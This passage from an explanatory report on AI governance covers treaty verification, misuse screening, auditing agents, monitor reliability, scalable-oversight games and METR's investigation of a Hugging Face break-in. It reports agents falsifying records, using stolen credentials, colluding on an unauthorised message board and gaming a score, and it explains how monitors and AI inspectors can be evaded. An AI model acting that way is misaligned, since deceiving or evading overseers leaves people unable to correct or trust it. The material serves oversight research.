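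Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using existing models, that smaller training runs could continue under monitoring, and that negotiators could change the thresholds. They also say the research restrictions would be narrow, although they expect these might eventually expand. This answers part of the objection, since a lot of safety research can use existing models. But the treaty is supposed to buy time to make AI safe, and a badly drawn ban would slow that work.

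A ban could also drive research into secrecy. Governments can now learn a great deal from published papers, including Google's on distributed training, but researchers who continued illegally would mostly stop publishing. They would also work more slowly, because they could not recruit openly or ask outsiders for help, and any colleague might report them. Scher would encourage such reports with rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Whistleblowers who fled abroad might get asylum for their families. These incentives might well expose a company with 200 employees, but they would do much less against a state that could threaten its scientists, or against three people working with a capable AI.

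The undefined boundary between permitted and prohibited research may be the hardest problem, because nearly any improvement in efficiency has both harmless and dangerous uses. A technique that halves the cost of running a hospital's model could also help a hidden laboratory. Under one of Scher's more concrete proposals, reviewers of training code would allow a new method only if they judged it irrelevant to frontier AI. Registering plans in advance would at least let researchers find out whether their work was legal before they risked prison. But Scher admits that the effects of research are inherently difficult to predict, so in practice the reviewers would decide project by project what the law prohibited.

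## How could AI help detect danger and enforce the rules?

METR and its colleagues needed AI agents to get through the records of the Hugging Face break-in, and a regulator would have far more to read. Under the laws and treaties proposed so far, it would receive safety plans, incident reports, chip records and training code from every large developer. AI companies already use AI to look for misuse and to test other models. Governments could use it for much more, but most of those uses are still being tested or have only been proposed.

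| Use | Input | Output | Who acts on it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for misuse | Users' conversations | Flagged accounts and groups of similar conversations | Company staff, sometimes the police | In operation |
| Auditing models | Conversations with the model, sometimes its internal activity | Suspected hidden behaviours | The developer | In operation |
| Finding data centres | Satellite images, permits, power records | Likely sites | Analysts, and inspectors if a treaty allows them | In use, with much of the work done by hand |
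| Spotting suspicious trade | Payments, customs records, company registers | Alerts | Banks and customs officers | In use against financial crime, proposed for chips |
| Checking companies' reports | Filings and technical records | Missing or inconsistent statements | Compliance staff or a regulator | On trial |
| Inspecting secrets under a treaty | Code, logs or model weights | An agreed verdict | Both governments | Proposed |

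### Screening what users ask for

According to DW, OpenAI's automated systems scan conversations in real time and pass the most serious cases to human reviewers. A reviewer decides whether the user has broken the rules, whether to close the account and whether to tell the police.

In June 2025 this process led OpenAI to close the account of a person who later carried out the killings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI did not tell the police. Its vice president of global policy explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" then required for a referral (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI has since relaxed that requirement, because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack to a chatbot. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same account today. OpenAI discovered a second account belonging to the perpetrator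 only after the person's name became public.

The software had therefore found the right person months before the attack, and the failures came afterwards. A better classifier would not have helped much if the threshold for calling the police had stayed the same. The lower threshold also has a drawback, since the police will presumably hear about more people who would never have hurt anyone.

A system that checks one conversation at a time can also miss a scheme spread across many accounts. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described a tool that Anthropic built partly for this purpose:

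1. A model summarises each conversation, for example by noting its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries with similar numbers.
3. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and description.
4. The software arranges the groups, which can number in the thousands, into a hierarchy that staff can explore like a map.

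When Anthropic uses Clio for general research, it discards groups of conversations that come from too few users, and a model removes any group whose description reveals private information. Anthropic switches off both protections for safety investigations, so that a small number of authorised employees can trace a suspicious group back to particular accounts. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed them. Anthropic does not ban anyone based on Clio's groupings alone.

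Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations, and it put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate, a billion would cost about $490,000, which a large AI company could easily afford. But sorting conversations by topic is easier than recognising a criminal, and Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. So although Clio is good at exposing spam networks, it is poor at finding the lone person with a virus whom Bostrom worries about most.

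Human investigators take over after a detection. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, they try to establish who the user is and what they were doing, ban the accounts, and use the case to strengthen the company's safeguards. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, some of all the accounts it banned in that time. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) traced over 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts run by three Chinese laboratories.

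Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one of the most serious, a suspected Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group's AI agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic says that it disrupted every operation in the report and shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate. But one criminal group had already used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

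These numbers are hard to interpret because a company can count only the misuse it catches. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages of an operation, so each company sees only part of it. A government could collect reports from all the companies, but those reports would not cover open-weight models that people run themselves.

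### AI that audits other AI

Developers also use AI agents to look for dangerous tendencies in their own models. Anthropic built one for its assessment of Claude 4 in 2025. It held hundreds of probing conversations at once, and in a trial it found 7 of the 10 behaviours researchers had planted in test models, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. A second agent wrote new tests, 88% of which measured what they were supposed to.

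In a larger trial, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and then trained them not to confess. The auditor, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each target, writing at most 25,000 tokens itself. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each target with each set of tools.

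The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of its runs with only a chat window, and in 58.0% when it also had the best tool. That tool used a helper model to write many varied snippets of text, which the target continued outside the usual chat format, where its secret was more likely to come out. Tools that examined the target's internal activity helped less.

The results depended heavily on how the target had learned its behaviour. When it was trained on documents describing the behaviour, the best tool exposed that behaviour in more than 80% of runs. When it was trained on examples of the behaviour and then penalised for confessing, the best tools lost most of their advantage. This is discouraging, because a developer that wanted to hide something would presumably choose the second method.

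What the auditor found also depended on its tools. With a chat window, it noticed a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. When it could also read summaries from another auditing program, it noticed the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the deference in 41. Auditors should use several tools, and stronger auditing models might do better than Haiku. Somebody would still have to check the results, since a run counted as a success even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong.

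The developer now runs these audits on its own models and decides what to do about the findings. The verifiers proposed in the FRONTIER Act could run the same agents themselves, which would let a small team examine far more models. They would have good reason to keep some of their methods secret, because a developer that knew exactly how the auditor worked could train its model to pass.

### Finding data centres and smuggled chips

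Finding data centres still depends a lot on people. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its researchers buy satellite images or pay for a satellite to take new ones. If they know only which county a data centre is in, they sometimes search free images by eye. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land and recognised the style of Amazon's buildings.

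The output is a public database of computing capacity, power use and construction dates. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists it as updated on 23 November 2026. A year earlier, it covered an estimated 15% of the AI computing power that chip manufacturers had delivered, according to 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*. Much of the rest was presumably in ordinary data centres that nobody had tried to hide.

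AI could do the first stage of the search by comparing this month's satellite images with last month's, flagging new substations and rows of cooling equipment, and sending the most likely sites to an analyst. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. Without agreed examples of what to look for, such software is harder to train and evaluate.

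Power records would help find hidden data centres, but many innocent sites would match too. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, so a site with 10,000 H100s would not stand out. At one megawatt, a hidden cluster of about 1,000 chips would look like a large hospital, a cold-storage warehouse or a telephone exchange. An AI system could compare every large, steady load with the business registered at the address and give inspectors a short list of mismatches to visit, such as a furniture warehouse that uses as much electricity as a hospital. This could expose an underground site that satellites can't detect, unless the operator generates its own power.

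AI can only find signals that sensors have recorded. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers an operator that puts its chips on the seabed. The data centre's heat would mix with the sea before it reached the surface, especially if the operator spread the chips out in deep, turbulent water. Satellites have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometres, but that plant is much larger, producing about 5,900 megawatts, and releases its water at one point on the surface. Inspectors would do better to look for the ships and equipment used to install the data centre, or to listen for it with underwater microphones.

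Governments could supplement the customer checks that Avellar recommends for chip sales by adapting the software that banks use against money laundering. The software flags payments that don't fit the customer's usual behaviour, and a bank employee reviews the alerts and reports suspicious cases to the authorities. A similar program for chips might flag a company that registered six weeks ago, has no website, and has just paid for $30 million of servers.

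This kind of monitoring is expensive. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an estimate that complying with financial-crime rules costs companies in the United States and Canada $61 billion a year. There is much less public evidence about how well this monitoring would catch chip smugglers, whose payments can look just like an honest server buyer's.

### Checking what companies report

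Reporting laws work badly when nobody checks the reports. LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* notes that companies commonly submit inaccurate or outdated information and that many agencies lack the resources to pursue them. A language model could compare a developer's safety plan with its incident reports, quarterly summaries and earlier filings. If the plan said every test would be automatically monitored, but an incident report described one that wasn't, the model would quote both passages to an official, who would ask the company to explain.

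*Governance-as-Code* (2026) describes a related trial on technical records. Its software turns some of the EU AI Act's requirements into automatic checks that run before a company releases a system. Auditors had spent 72 hours examining a chatbot by hand. Reproducing all their findings with the software took 18 hours, 14 of which people spent reviewing the failures it flagged. Three of the findings could bring penalties: the chatbot lacked human oversight, ongoing risk management and the required label on its output.

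Most of the saving was in collecting evidence, and the company already had the necessary information but hadn't checked it. A trial on one chatbot cannot show how the software would perform elsewhere, and matching a manual audit does not reveal problems that both missed. The checks cover Articles 8 to 15 and Article 50 of the Act, which deal mainly with high-risk uses and labelling, but not the separate duties for frontier models, which are vaguer and probably harder to automate.

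### Does cheaper compliance justify stricter rules?

Opponents of AI regulation often point to its cost. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that complying with the EU AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost, and another that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. This objection becomes weaker if AI can do most of the work of compliance. In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025) expects the costs to almost vanish.

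O'Keefe and Frazier, who say they are generally on opposite sides of the debate about regulating AI, are more cautious. They expect AI to take over much of the compliance work that people do on computers, such as running safety tests, watching for incidents, writing reports and answering regulators' questions. But software cannot physically guard a data centre or shorten a waiting period set by law. If a law forbids a developer to distribute a model's weights for six months, the wait costs as much with AI as without it.

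O'Keefe and Frazier's main proposal is an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a rule until software can do most of the work of complying with it. They imagine a law against the unauthorised export of AI models that make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect one month after the Commerce Secretary found that an automated test could identify such models. The test would have to cost at most $10,000 per model and misclassify at most 1% of dangerous models and 1% of harmless ones. These numbers are illustrative.

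Such a clause would limit what a small company had to pay and show software firms that a market for the test was coming. But O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that a dangerous model might exist before the test does, in which case the law would not yet apply when it was most needed. They also warn that a malicious developer could use the test's scores to train a model to be better at engineering pathogens.

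They also suggest rewarding companies that use approved compliance software properly, for instance with fewer inspections or a presumption that they have obeyed the law. A company that fed the software misleading information would lose these benefits. Regulators would still need to make some unannounced checks, or they might never find out which companies were doing that.

Lower costs strengthen the case for stricter rules, because a government can demand more safety for the same price. But they matter little to the largest developers, since €400,000 is about 0.01% of the $3.3 billion that a company at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends on AI each year. Delays, leaked secrets and orders to stop are bigger risks for these companies, and automation does much less to prevent them.

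The saving would matter more to start-ups and universities. If training becomes so cheap that rules have to cover thousands of developers, automated checks could make them bearable. But even a rule that is cheap to follow can do harm, as automated review of every AI paper before publication might.

### A sealed AI inspector

Companies and governments are reluctant to show secrets to human inspectors, who will remember them, but an AI inspector's memory could be erased after the inspection. O'Keefe and Frazier describe a domestic version of this idea, in which a company asks a regulator's AI system for legal guidance and no official reads the company's information unless a dispute makes it relevant.

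*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a simple way to verify compliance with a treaty. One country writes a program that another country must run on every input and output of its AI models. The program can report only a very small amount of information, such as "permitted" or "not permitted". A multinational committee could examine anything marked "not permitted" on computers with no outside connection.

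A more ambitious version would use a general-purpose model, which could read computer code and training logs as a human expert would:

1. Two governments agree on a question, for example whether a training run used a banned method, and on the possible answers: "compliant", "not compliant" and "unclear".
2. They choose a model and its instructions. Both test it, and both keep a digital fingerprint so that neither can replace it later.
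3. They install it on a sealed computer with no network connection.
4. The government under inspection loads the secret material.
5. The model examines the material, and the computer displays one of the three answers.
6. Both governments watch while technicians erase or destroy everything that stored the material.

Keeping the answer short protects the secrets. A choice among three answers carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of information, so a thousand inspections could reveal no more than about 200 bytes. The weights of a leading open model fill about a terabyte, or 10^12 bytes. A few bits can still be valuable if one side chooses its questions cleverly. It could ask whether a run exceeded 10^25 operations, then 2 × 10^25 and so on, and soon work out how large the run was. To prevent this, the governments would need to fix the questions in advance. They would also have to release every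 answer after the same delay, because the time the computer took could reveal information too.

For the inspection to work, both governments would have to trust several things:

- **The computer.** A hidden transmitter could leak the secrets, and a hidden flaw could change the verdict.
- **The model.** Whoever trained it might have given it a secret loyalty. This is one of the behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues planted, and AI auditors often failed to find what they had hidden.
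- **The material.** A government could load an innocent version of its code. The inspectors would need to compare it with records from the data centre, such as the fingerprinted logs described earlier.
- **The model's resistance to tricks.** A comment buried in the code might contain instructions designed to make the model answer "compliant".
- **The erasure.** Destroying the memory chips in front of both sides would be the safest method.

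Some of these requirements conflict. A government will not trust the model without studying it closely, but close study also gives the government time to find a way to trick it. The two sides could reduce this problem by approving several models and choosing one at random on the day it is used.

A verdict of "not compliant" would also be hard to act on, because nobody could find out how the erased model had reached it. The governments could agree to have a human committee examine the material after such a verdict, but then the accused government would have to reveal its secrets to people after all.

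None of this technology is ready for use between two hostile states. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes from the history of nuclear inspections that governments should develop secure, privacy-preserving checks in advance, and start with an incomplete system whose gaps they could close quickly once they had the political will.

### The AI Nanny

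In the uses described so far, people decide how to act on the AI's findings. The AI researcher Goertzel (2011) proposed in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* that an AI should make those decisions too. His "AI Nanny" would be smarter than people, perhaps by as much as people are smarter than apes, but not vastly superhuman. It would be connected to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge number of robots. It would prevent anyone from developing technologies that threatened its mission while humanity worked out how to build superintelligence safely. Within 200 years, it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

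The AI Nanny's designers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it. In a later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel also considered a Nanny that would hold back superintelligence forever.

Goertzel's argument has five premises:

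1. Nobody can practically stop technology from advancing.
2. As it advances, people can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People become less and less able to monitor it and prevent disasters.
4. A Nanny is much easier to build than a superintelligence that would probably be good for humanity.
5. A permanent or very long-term limit on new technology is undesirable.

The second and third premises resemble the general argument for more surveillance, so the fourth sets his proposal apart. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon rejected it. As LessWrong's *Nanny AI* summarises their objection, making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a safe superintelligence. Researchers who had solved those problems would have much less need for a Nanny, and building one without solving them would mean giving a robot army to an AI that researchers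 could not control.

Goertzel replied that an AI designed to pursue fixed goals has no reason to become selfish, and that the saying that power corrupts describes human psychology. He conceded that nobody can specify the goals perfectly. As a partial remedy, he proposed making the Nanny open to the possibility that it had misunderstood its goals, though he admitted that it might misunderstand this instruction too.

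Goertzel also accepted that the problem might be more serious for an AI that its designers poorly understood, but he expected the first advanced systems to have explicit, programmed goals. Today's leading models instead learn their behaviour through training, and their developers only partly understand how they work. OpenAI's agents showed in July how badly that learned behaviour can differ from what a developer wants. The problem Goertzel considered avoidable therefore applies to today's most capable systems.

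Alexey Turchin, who writes about global catastrophic risks, later described a version that relies on narrow AI rather than a superhuman mind. Narrow AI systems excel at particular tasks, such as breaking codes, analysing intelligence or planning a war. The intelligence service of a nuclear power, probably the United States or China, would use them to gain a decisive advantage over every other country. It would then set up a worldwide "AI police" to find and stop unauthorised work on advanced AI. Turchin presents this as what a purely rational actor might do, not as a recommendation. He warns that the attempt could start a world war or produce a corrupt global dictatorship.

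Both proposals need the kind of power they are meant to guard against. Nobody could overrule Goertzel's Nanny, and Turchin's police would need the backing of a state that no other state could resist. Goertzel compares the Nanny to government, which he calls offensive but necessary because people would be worse off without it. The comparison supports having some authority over dangerous technology, but people can vote out or overthrow a bad government. If the Nanny's designers got its goals wrong, its inhibition against changing them could preserve the mistake for 200 years.

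## How reliable are AI monitors as the systems they watch improve?

When danger is rare, most of an AI monitor's alarms will be false even if the monitor seldom makes a mistake. Suppose people have a billion sessions with AI models in a week, and 1,000 are dangerous. A monitor catches 99% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It finds 990 real cases and raises about a million false alarms, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real.

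If a share b of sessions is dangerous, and the monitor flags a share s of the dangerous sessions and a share f of the harmless ones, the share of alarms that are real is:

s × b ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Because b is so small here, improving s hardly helps. A monitor that caught every dangerous session would find ten more cases and still raise a million false alarms. For half of its alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless session in a million.

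### Adding a second stage of review

Reviewing a million alarms a week at ten minutes each would take about 4,200 full-time reviewers. A company could instead have a second AI monitor examine the alarms before people see them. Suppose this monitor passes on 95% of the real cases. The table shows how much the results depend on the share of false alarms it also passes on.

| What reaches human reviewers each week | Real cases | False alarms | Share that are real | Reviewers needed |
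|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the first monitor flags | 990 | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 4,200 |
| What remains if the second monitor passes on 1% of false alarms | 940 | 10,000 | 1 in 12 | 46 |
| What remains if it passes on 20% of them | 940 | 200,000 | 1 in 214 | 840 |

If a reviewer costs $100,000 a year, the better second monitor cuts the annual wage bill from about $420 million to under $5 million, but it misses about 50 real cases on top of the ten that the first monitor missed. Running it would cost $100,000 a week at ten cents an alarm. At the roughly $300 per transcript that METR's investigators spent on the Hugging Face break-in, it would cost $300 million a week, though those transcripts were far longer than most conversations.

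The 20% row may be closer to reality than the 1% row. The harmless sessions that the first monitor flags are the ones that look dangerous, such as a novelist's questions about poisons, and a similar model may well make the same mistake.

Human reviewers also become less reliable as the number of alarms grows. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how people who oversee fast automated processes start to trust the software too much and approve requests by reflex. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this mathematically. In the model, sending more cases to a reviewer catches dangers the software would let through, but it also tires the reviewer, who then lets more through, so the safest number to send is fewer than all of them. That conclusion follows from an assumption about how people tire, which the paper did not test on real reviewers.

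A monitor's alarms are much more likely to be correct where misbehaviour is common. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in OpenAI's July tests used the unauthorised message board. If there were 30,000 agents, the monitor in the example would have flagged about 1,190 of the 1,200 and only 29 others. This is a good reason to monitor a developer's riskiest tests before monitoring the public. But an agent may take a thousand actions in one session. A monitor that judged each action separately, and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them at random, would raise an alarm in about 63% of harmless sessions.

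### Why a monitor may fall behind

A monitor's error rates can change when the system it watches improves. A more capable model may write code whose effects the monitor cannot work out, give a more convincing innocent explanation, or do more in an hour than anyone has the resources to check.

If the monitor in the example started catching only half of the dangerous sessions, its weekly total would fall by about 490 alarms out of a million, which nobody would notice. To detect the decline, its owner would have to keep testing it on known cases. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some test results for their own monitors, but outsiders cannot use these results to work out how many real cases would pass every stage of filtering and reach a person.

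Monitors have some advantages too. Checking work is often easier than doing it, and a monitor's owner can swap in a better model whenever one comes out. A government may not be able to do that, since it might have only public models to watch a company's stronger internal ones.

### Guards against Houdinis

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much a weaker overseer loses as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something. They then rated the players with Elo, the system used in chess, in which ratings G and H predict the Guard's chance of winning:

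1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400))

Each model received separate ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini. A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. A 400-point gap in general ability can mean a larger or smaller gap in a particular game, because extra intelligence helps more in some games than in others.

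Engels and colleagues' main results assume a chain of oversight in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still, and so on up to the target. Every check has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. They calculated the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | The Guard's job | Success across a 400-point general gap |
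|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out, with other villagers, which player is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that the Houdini has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is no better than the others, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, while a player acting at random in the other games almost never wins.

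The success rates fall further as the gap between Guards and Houdinis widens, but Guards may do better if both sides improve together. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, a given rise in general ability helped Guards more than Houdinis. In Backdoor Code it helped Houdinis more, mainly because stronger Houdinis wrote more backdoors that worked. These were no harder to spot than the working backdoors of weaker Houdinis.

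These games are only loosely similar to real supervision. The Houdinis misbehaved because a prompt told them to, and describing an escape to a narrator (also a language model) is much easier than escaping. The backdoors were often obvious to people. Engels and colleagues ran only single contests and calculated the results of the chains by assuming that each step was independent. In practice, one bad check could corrupt all the later ones. The 9.4% is therefore not an estimate of the chance that people would keep control of a superintelligence.

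Their point about repetition holds even if the games are unrealistic. If oversight fails with probability p for each new generation of models, and any failure is permanent, the chance that oversight lasts through n generations is (1 − p)^n. With a 5% failure rate and a new generation every six months, that chance falls below half in about seven years.

### More recent tests

Later experiments use tasks closer to real work. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), agents attempted an extra task alongside their assigned one, and another model tried to detect it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the monitor's accuracy depended on how capable it was relative to the agent.

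*FormalJudge* (2026) tested the effect of the agent's size more directly. It paired judges and agents drawn from the same four sizes of the Qwen-2.5 model, and asked the judges to detect deception in the agents' records. Accuracy fell substantially as the agents got larger. Asking the judge to reason first did not reliably help, because the false records were coherent. When the judge used formal verification, in which software checks precisely stated conditions by logic, accuracy stayed above 90% for every size of agent. However, these are small, old models, and it is hard to state some conditions precisely enough for the method to check. A rule such as "the agent sent no money without approval" is much easier to write than one that determines whether an agent's research plan is harmless.

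*Monitoring Monitorability*, a study published by OpenAI, found that a weak monitor watching a strong agent improved when it had more computing power to think with, and improved faster if it could also read the agent's reasoning. The study also found that a developer could replace a model with a smaller one that reasons for longer, which can be equally capable and easier to monitor but costs more to run. A regulator could require this replacement for the riskiest uses. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* warns that monitorability scores depend partly on the monitor's own ability, so a low score may mean that the agent's reasoning is obscure or only that the monitor is weak.

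Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* studies a related problem, in which a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one. It scores the result from 0, if the strong model ends up no better than the weak one, to 1, if the strong model reaches its full ability. Nine copies of Claude searched for better training methods and beat a human team. But the gains vanished in production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, and Anthropic says the copies also gamed the score in ways it had not expected. A method that works in a test of weak supervision may therefore fail in production.

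### METR's AI analysts

The Hugging Face investigation is a rare public example of people relying on AI analysts in a real emergency. Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI, so they used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyze most of the transcripts.

The analysts went through the whole collection twelve times, each time looking for a different kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with records. They listed relevant entries and rated each from 1 to 5 for importance. Other agents then read the highest-rated entries and some chosen at random, and wrote up their conclusions. The investigators spot-checked this work by reading selected passages themselves. They also compared their estimated times for the agents' actions with 20 exact times from OpenAI.

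The search for missing agents also relied on AI. It tried to trace 100 random messages to their authors, and an analyst found the exact action behind 93 of them and a likely author for six more. An earlier, less thorough search of a smaller set of transcripts traced three of 15 messages about the attack to their authors, while a more detailed search by OpenAI traced six.

The analysts made other mistakes. An early search for deception overlooked the entries that agents had falsified. A later search found falsified entries in 96 transcripts but still missed some by the agent that had started the message board. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered warning people produced ten results, but only three to six were genuine.

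Wijk and colleagues worried that they had missed other errors and that the analysts were too charitable. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding label. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second analyst, asked to check, suggested that the summary might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

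The investigators also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them. It had knowingly joined other agents in unauthorised activity, and reading about the agents' cooperation might have made it more inclined to protect them. The investigators did not catch it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

The investigators thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but no human team could have read so much in six days. The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of the final twelve searches.

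A regulator could reduce these problems by having another company's model read some of the records, and by planting known examples of misconduct in the records to see how many the analysts miss. Models from different companies may still miss some of the same things, so people would also need to read a random sample.

### Is advanced AI impossible to monitor?

Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, argues that nobody can fully monitor advanced AI, even with the help of other AI. By monitoring he means accurately predicting a system's advanced capabilities and possible unsafe effects, whatever input it receives, early enough to intervene. He gives many reasons why this is impossible:

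- New abilities can appear that nobody thought to test for.
- A system can act faster than people can react, and there may be too many copies to watch.
- It may behave well only while it knows that someone is watching, or until it is powerful enough to stop cooperating.
- There may be no shortcut for predicting what a complex system will do, short of running it.
- Whoever trains a model can plant a hidden trigger that is practically undetectable, even to someone who can inspect the whole model.

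These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could predict everything an advanced system might do. But the definition is so demanding that people would fail it too. No bank can predict every fraud its employees might commit, yet banks catch many by checking transactions. Similarly, most of the monitoring governments need aims to notice a break-in or a forbidden training run soon after it starts. Yampolskiy himself says that detailed logs, AI systems that monitor one another, and other measures could make advanced AI "somewhat safer".

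Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, replaces the question of whether monitoring is possible with a measure of how much is possible. Let D be the difference between the records that safe and unsafe behaviour leave behind, from 0 if they are indistinguishable to 1 if they never overlap. A monitor that reads one record can be right, averaged over safe and unsafe cases, at most this often:

½ + D ÷ 2

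If D is 0.6, for example, even a superintelligent monitor could score at most 80%. Xu tested nine language models on an assistant that sometimes gave one customer another customer's details. The models could only guess when the leaked detail looked like any other address, because D was 0. When the assistant gave a blood type as a delivery address, D was 1 and a 20-line program scored 100%, but the models averaged only 61%. Telling them what to check raised the average to 84%. Much of the problem was therefore poor instructions.

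Some questions, such as whether a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested, require comparing two runs. In Xu's leak test, models that had a real second run and a rule for comparing the two scored 90%, while models that had to imagine the second run scored 50%. Officials who can only read a company's logs may therefore be unable to answer such questions, however good their software is, and would need the right to run the model again.

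*Interactive Monitoring* (Shan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that monitors less capable than an agent could still reduce its misbehaviour by questioning it. Yampolskiy's claim that less advanced agents cannot monitor more advanced ones is therefore too strong for today's systems. But a superintelligence might be much further ahead of its monitors than the agents in these tests were, so the results are weak evidence about a gap of that size.

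A government could try to close the gap with smarter monitors, but Yampolskiy warns that these might themselves become hard to understand and control. Allowing a monitor only to read records and write reports would limit the damage it could do directly. But this would not solve the problem METR faced, because GPT-5.6 Sol could have misled the investigators through its reports alone.

Yampolskiy's argument therefore implies that the absence of alarms cannot prove a system safe, but it does not rule out useful partial monitoring. How much partial monitoring helps depends on what people do after an alarm. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of an AI's attempts to escape, and each attempt is independent. If officials shut the AI down the first time it is caught, its chance of ever escaping is at most about 10%, even if it keeps trying after undetected failures. If they let it continue after every alarm,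 it has a better than even chance of getting an attempt past the monitor within seven tries.

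## Could rival states check on one another?

A government that receives an alarm about an AI can shut the AI down only if it is running somewhere the government's officials can reach. The United States and China have no authority over each other's laboratories, so a pause by the United States alone might gain only the six months or so mentioned earlier. If China were the only other country to pause, Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft treaty, expect the next-closest developer to catch up in a couple of years.

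Under an agreement to stop, each government would fear that its rival might carry on in secret, and that the inspections meant to prevent this might expose its own secrets. Reducing one fear tends to increase the other. This problem is worse for AI than it was for missiles, because an inspector can count missiles without learning how to build one, while reading training code may reveal the method, and a stolen copy of the weights works as well as the original. The sealed AI inspectors described earlier might eventually help, but they are not ready for use between hostile states.

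The draft treaty would have the United States and China agree to stop work toward superintelligence, let inspectors in, and use force only as a last resort. A second proposal would start with a threat of sabotage and use it to obtain inspections.

### A treaty led by the United States and China

The draft treaty defines superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so the treaty presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits without permission is trying to build one. Members would have to move every cluster above the 16-chip allowance into a monitored facility, and countries that refused to join could not obtain AI chips. Taiwan, which makes most of those chips, could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for its nuclear sites under an arrangement with the United States and the International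 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern and fund the agreement. Below it, a technical body would track chips, monitor their use and classify research. Its head could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

A country that suspected another of cheating could go through these steps:

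1. It notifies the other country, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.
2. If the explanation is unconvincing, it asks the Council for a challenge inspection, meaning a visit to a suspected site at short notice.
3. If the Council agrees, the host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Officials can watch the site in the meantime and search anyone who leaves. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.
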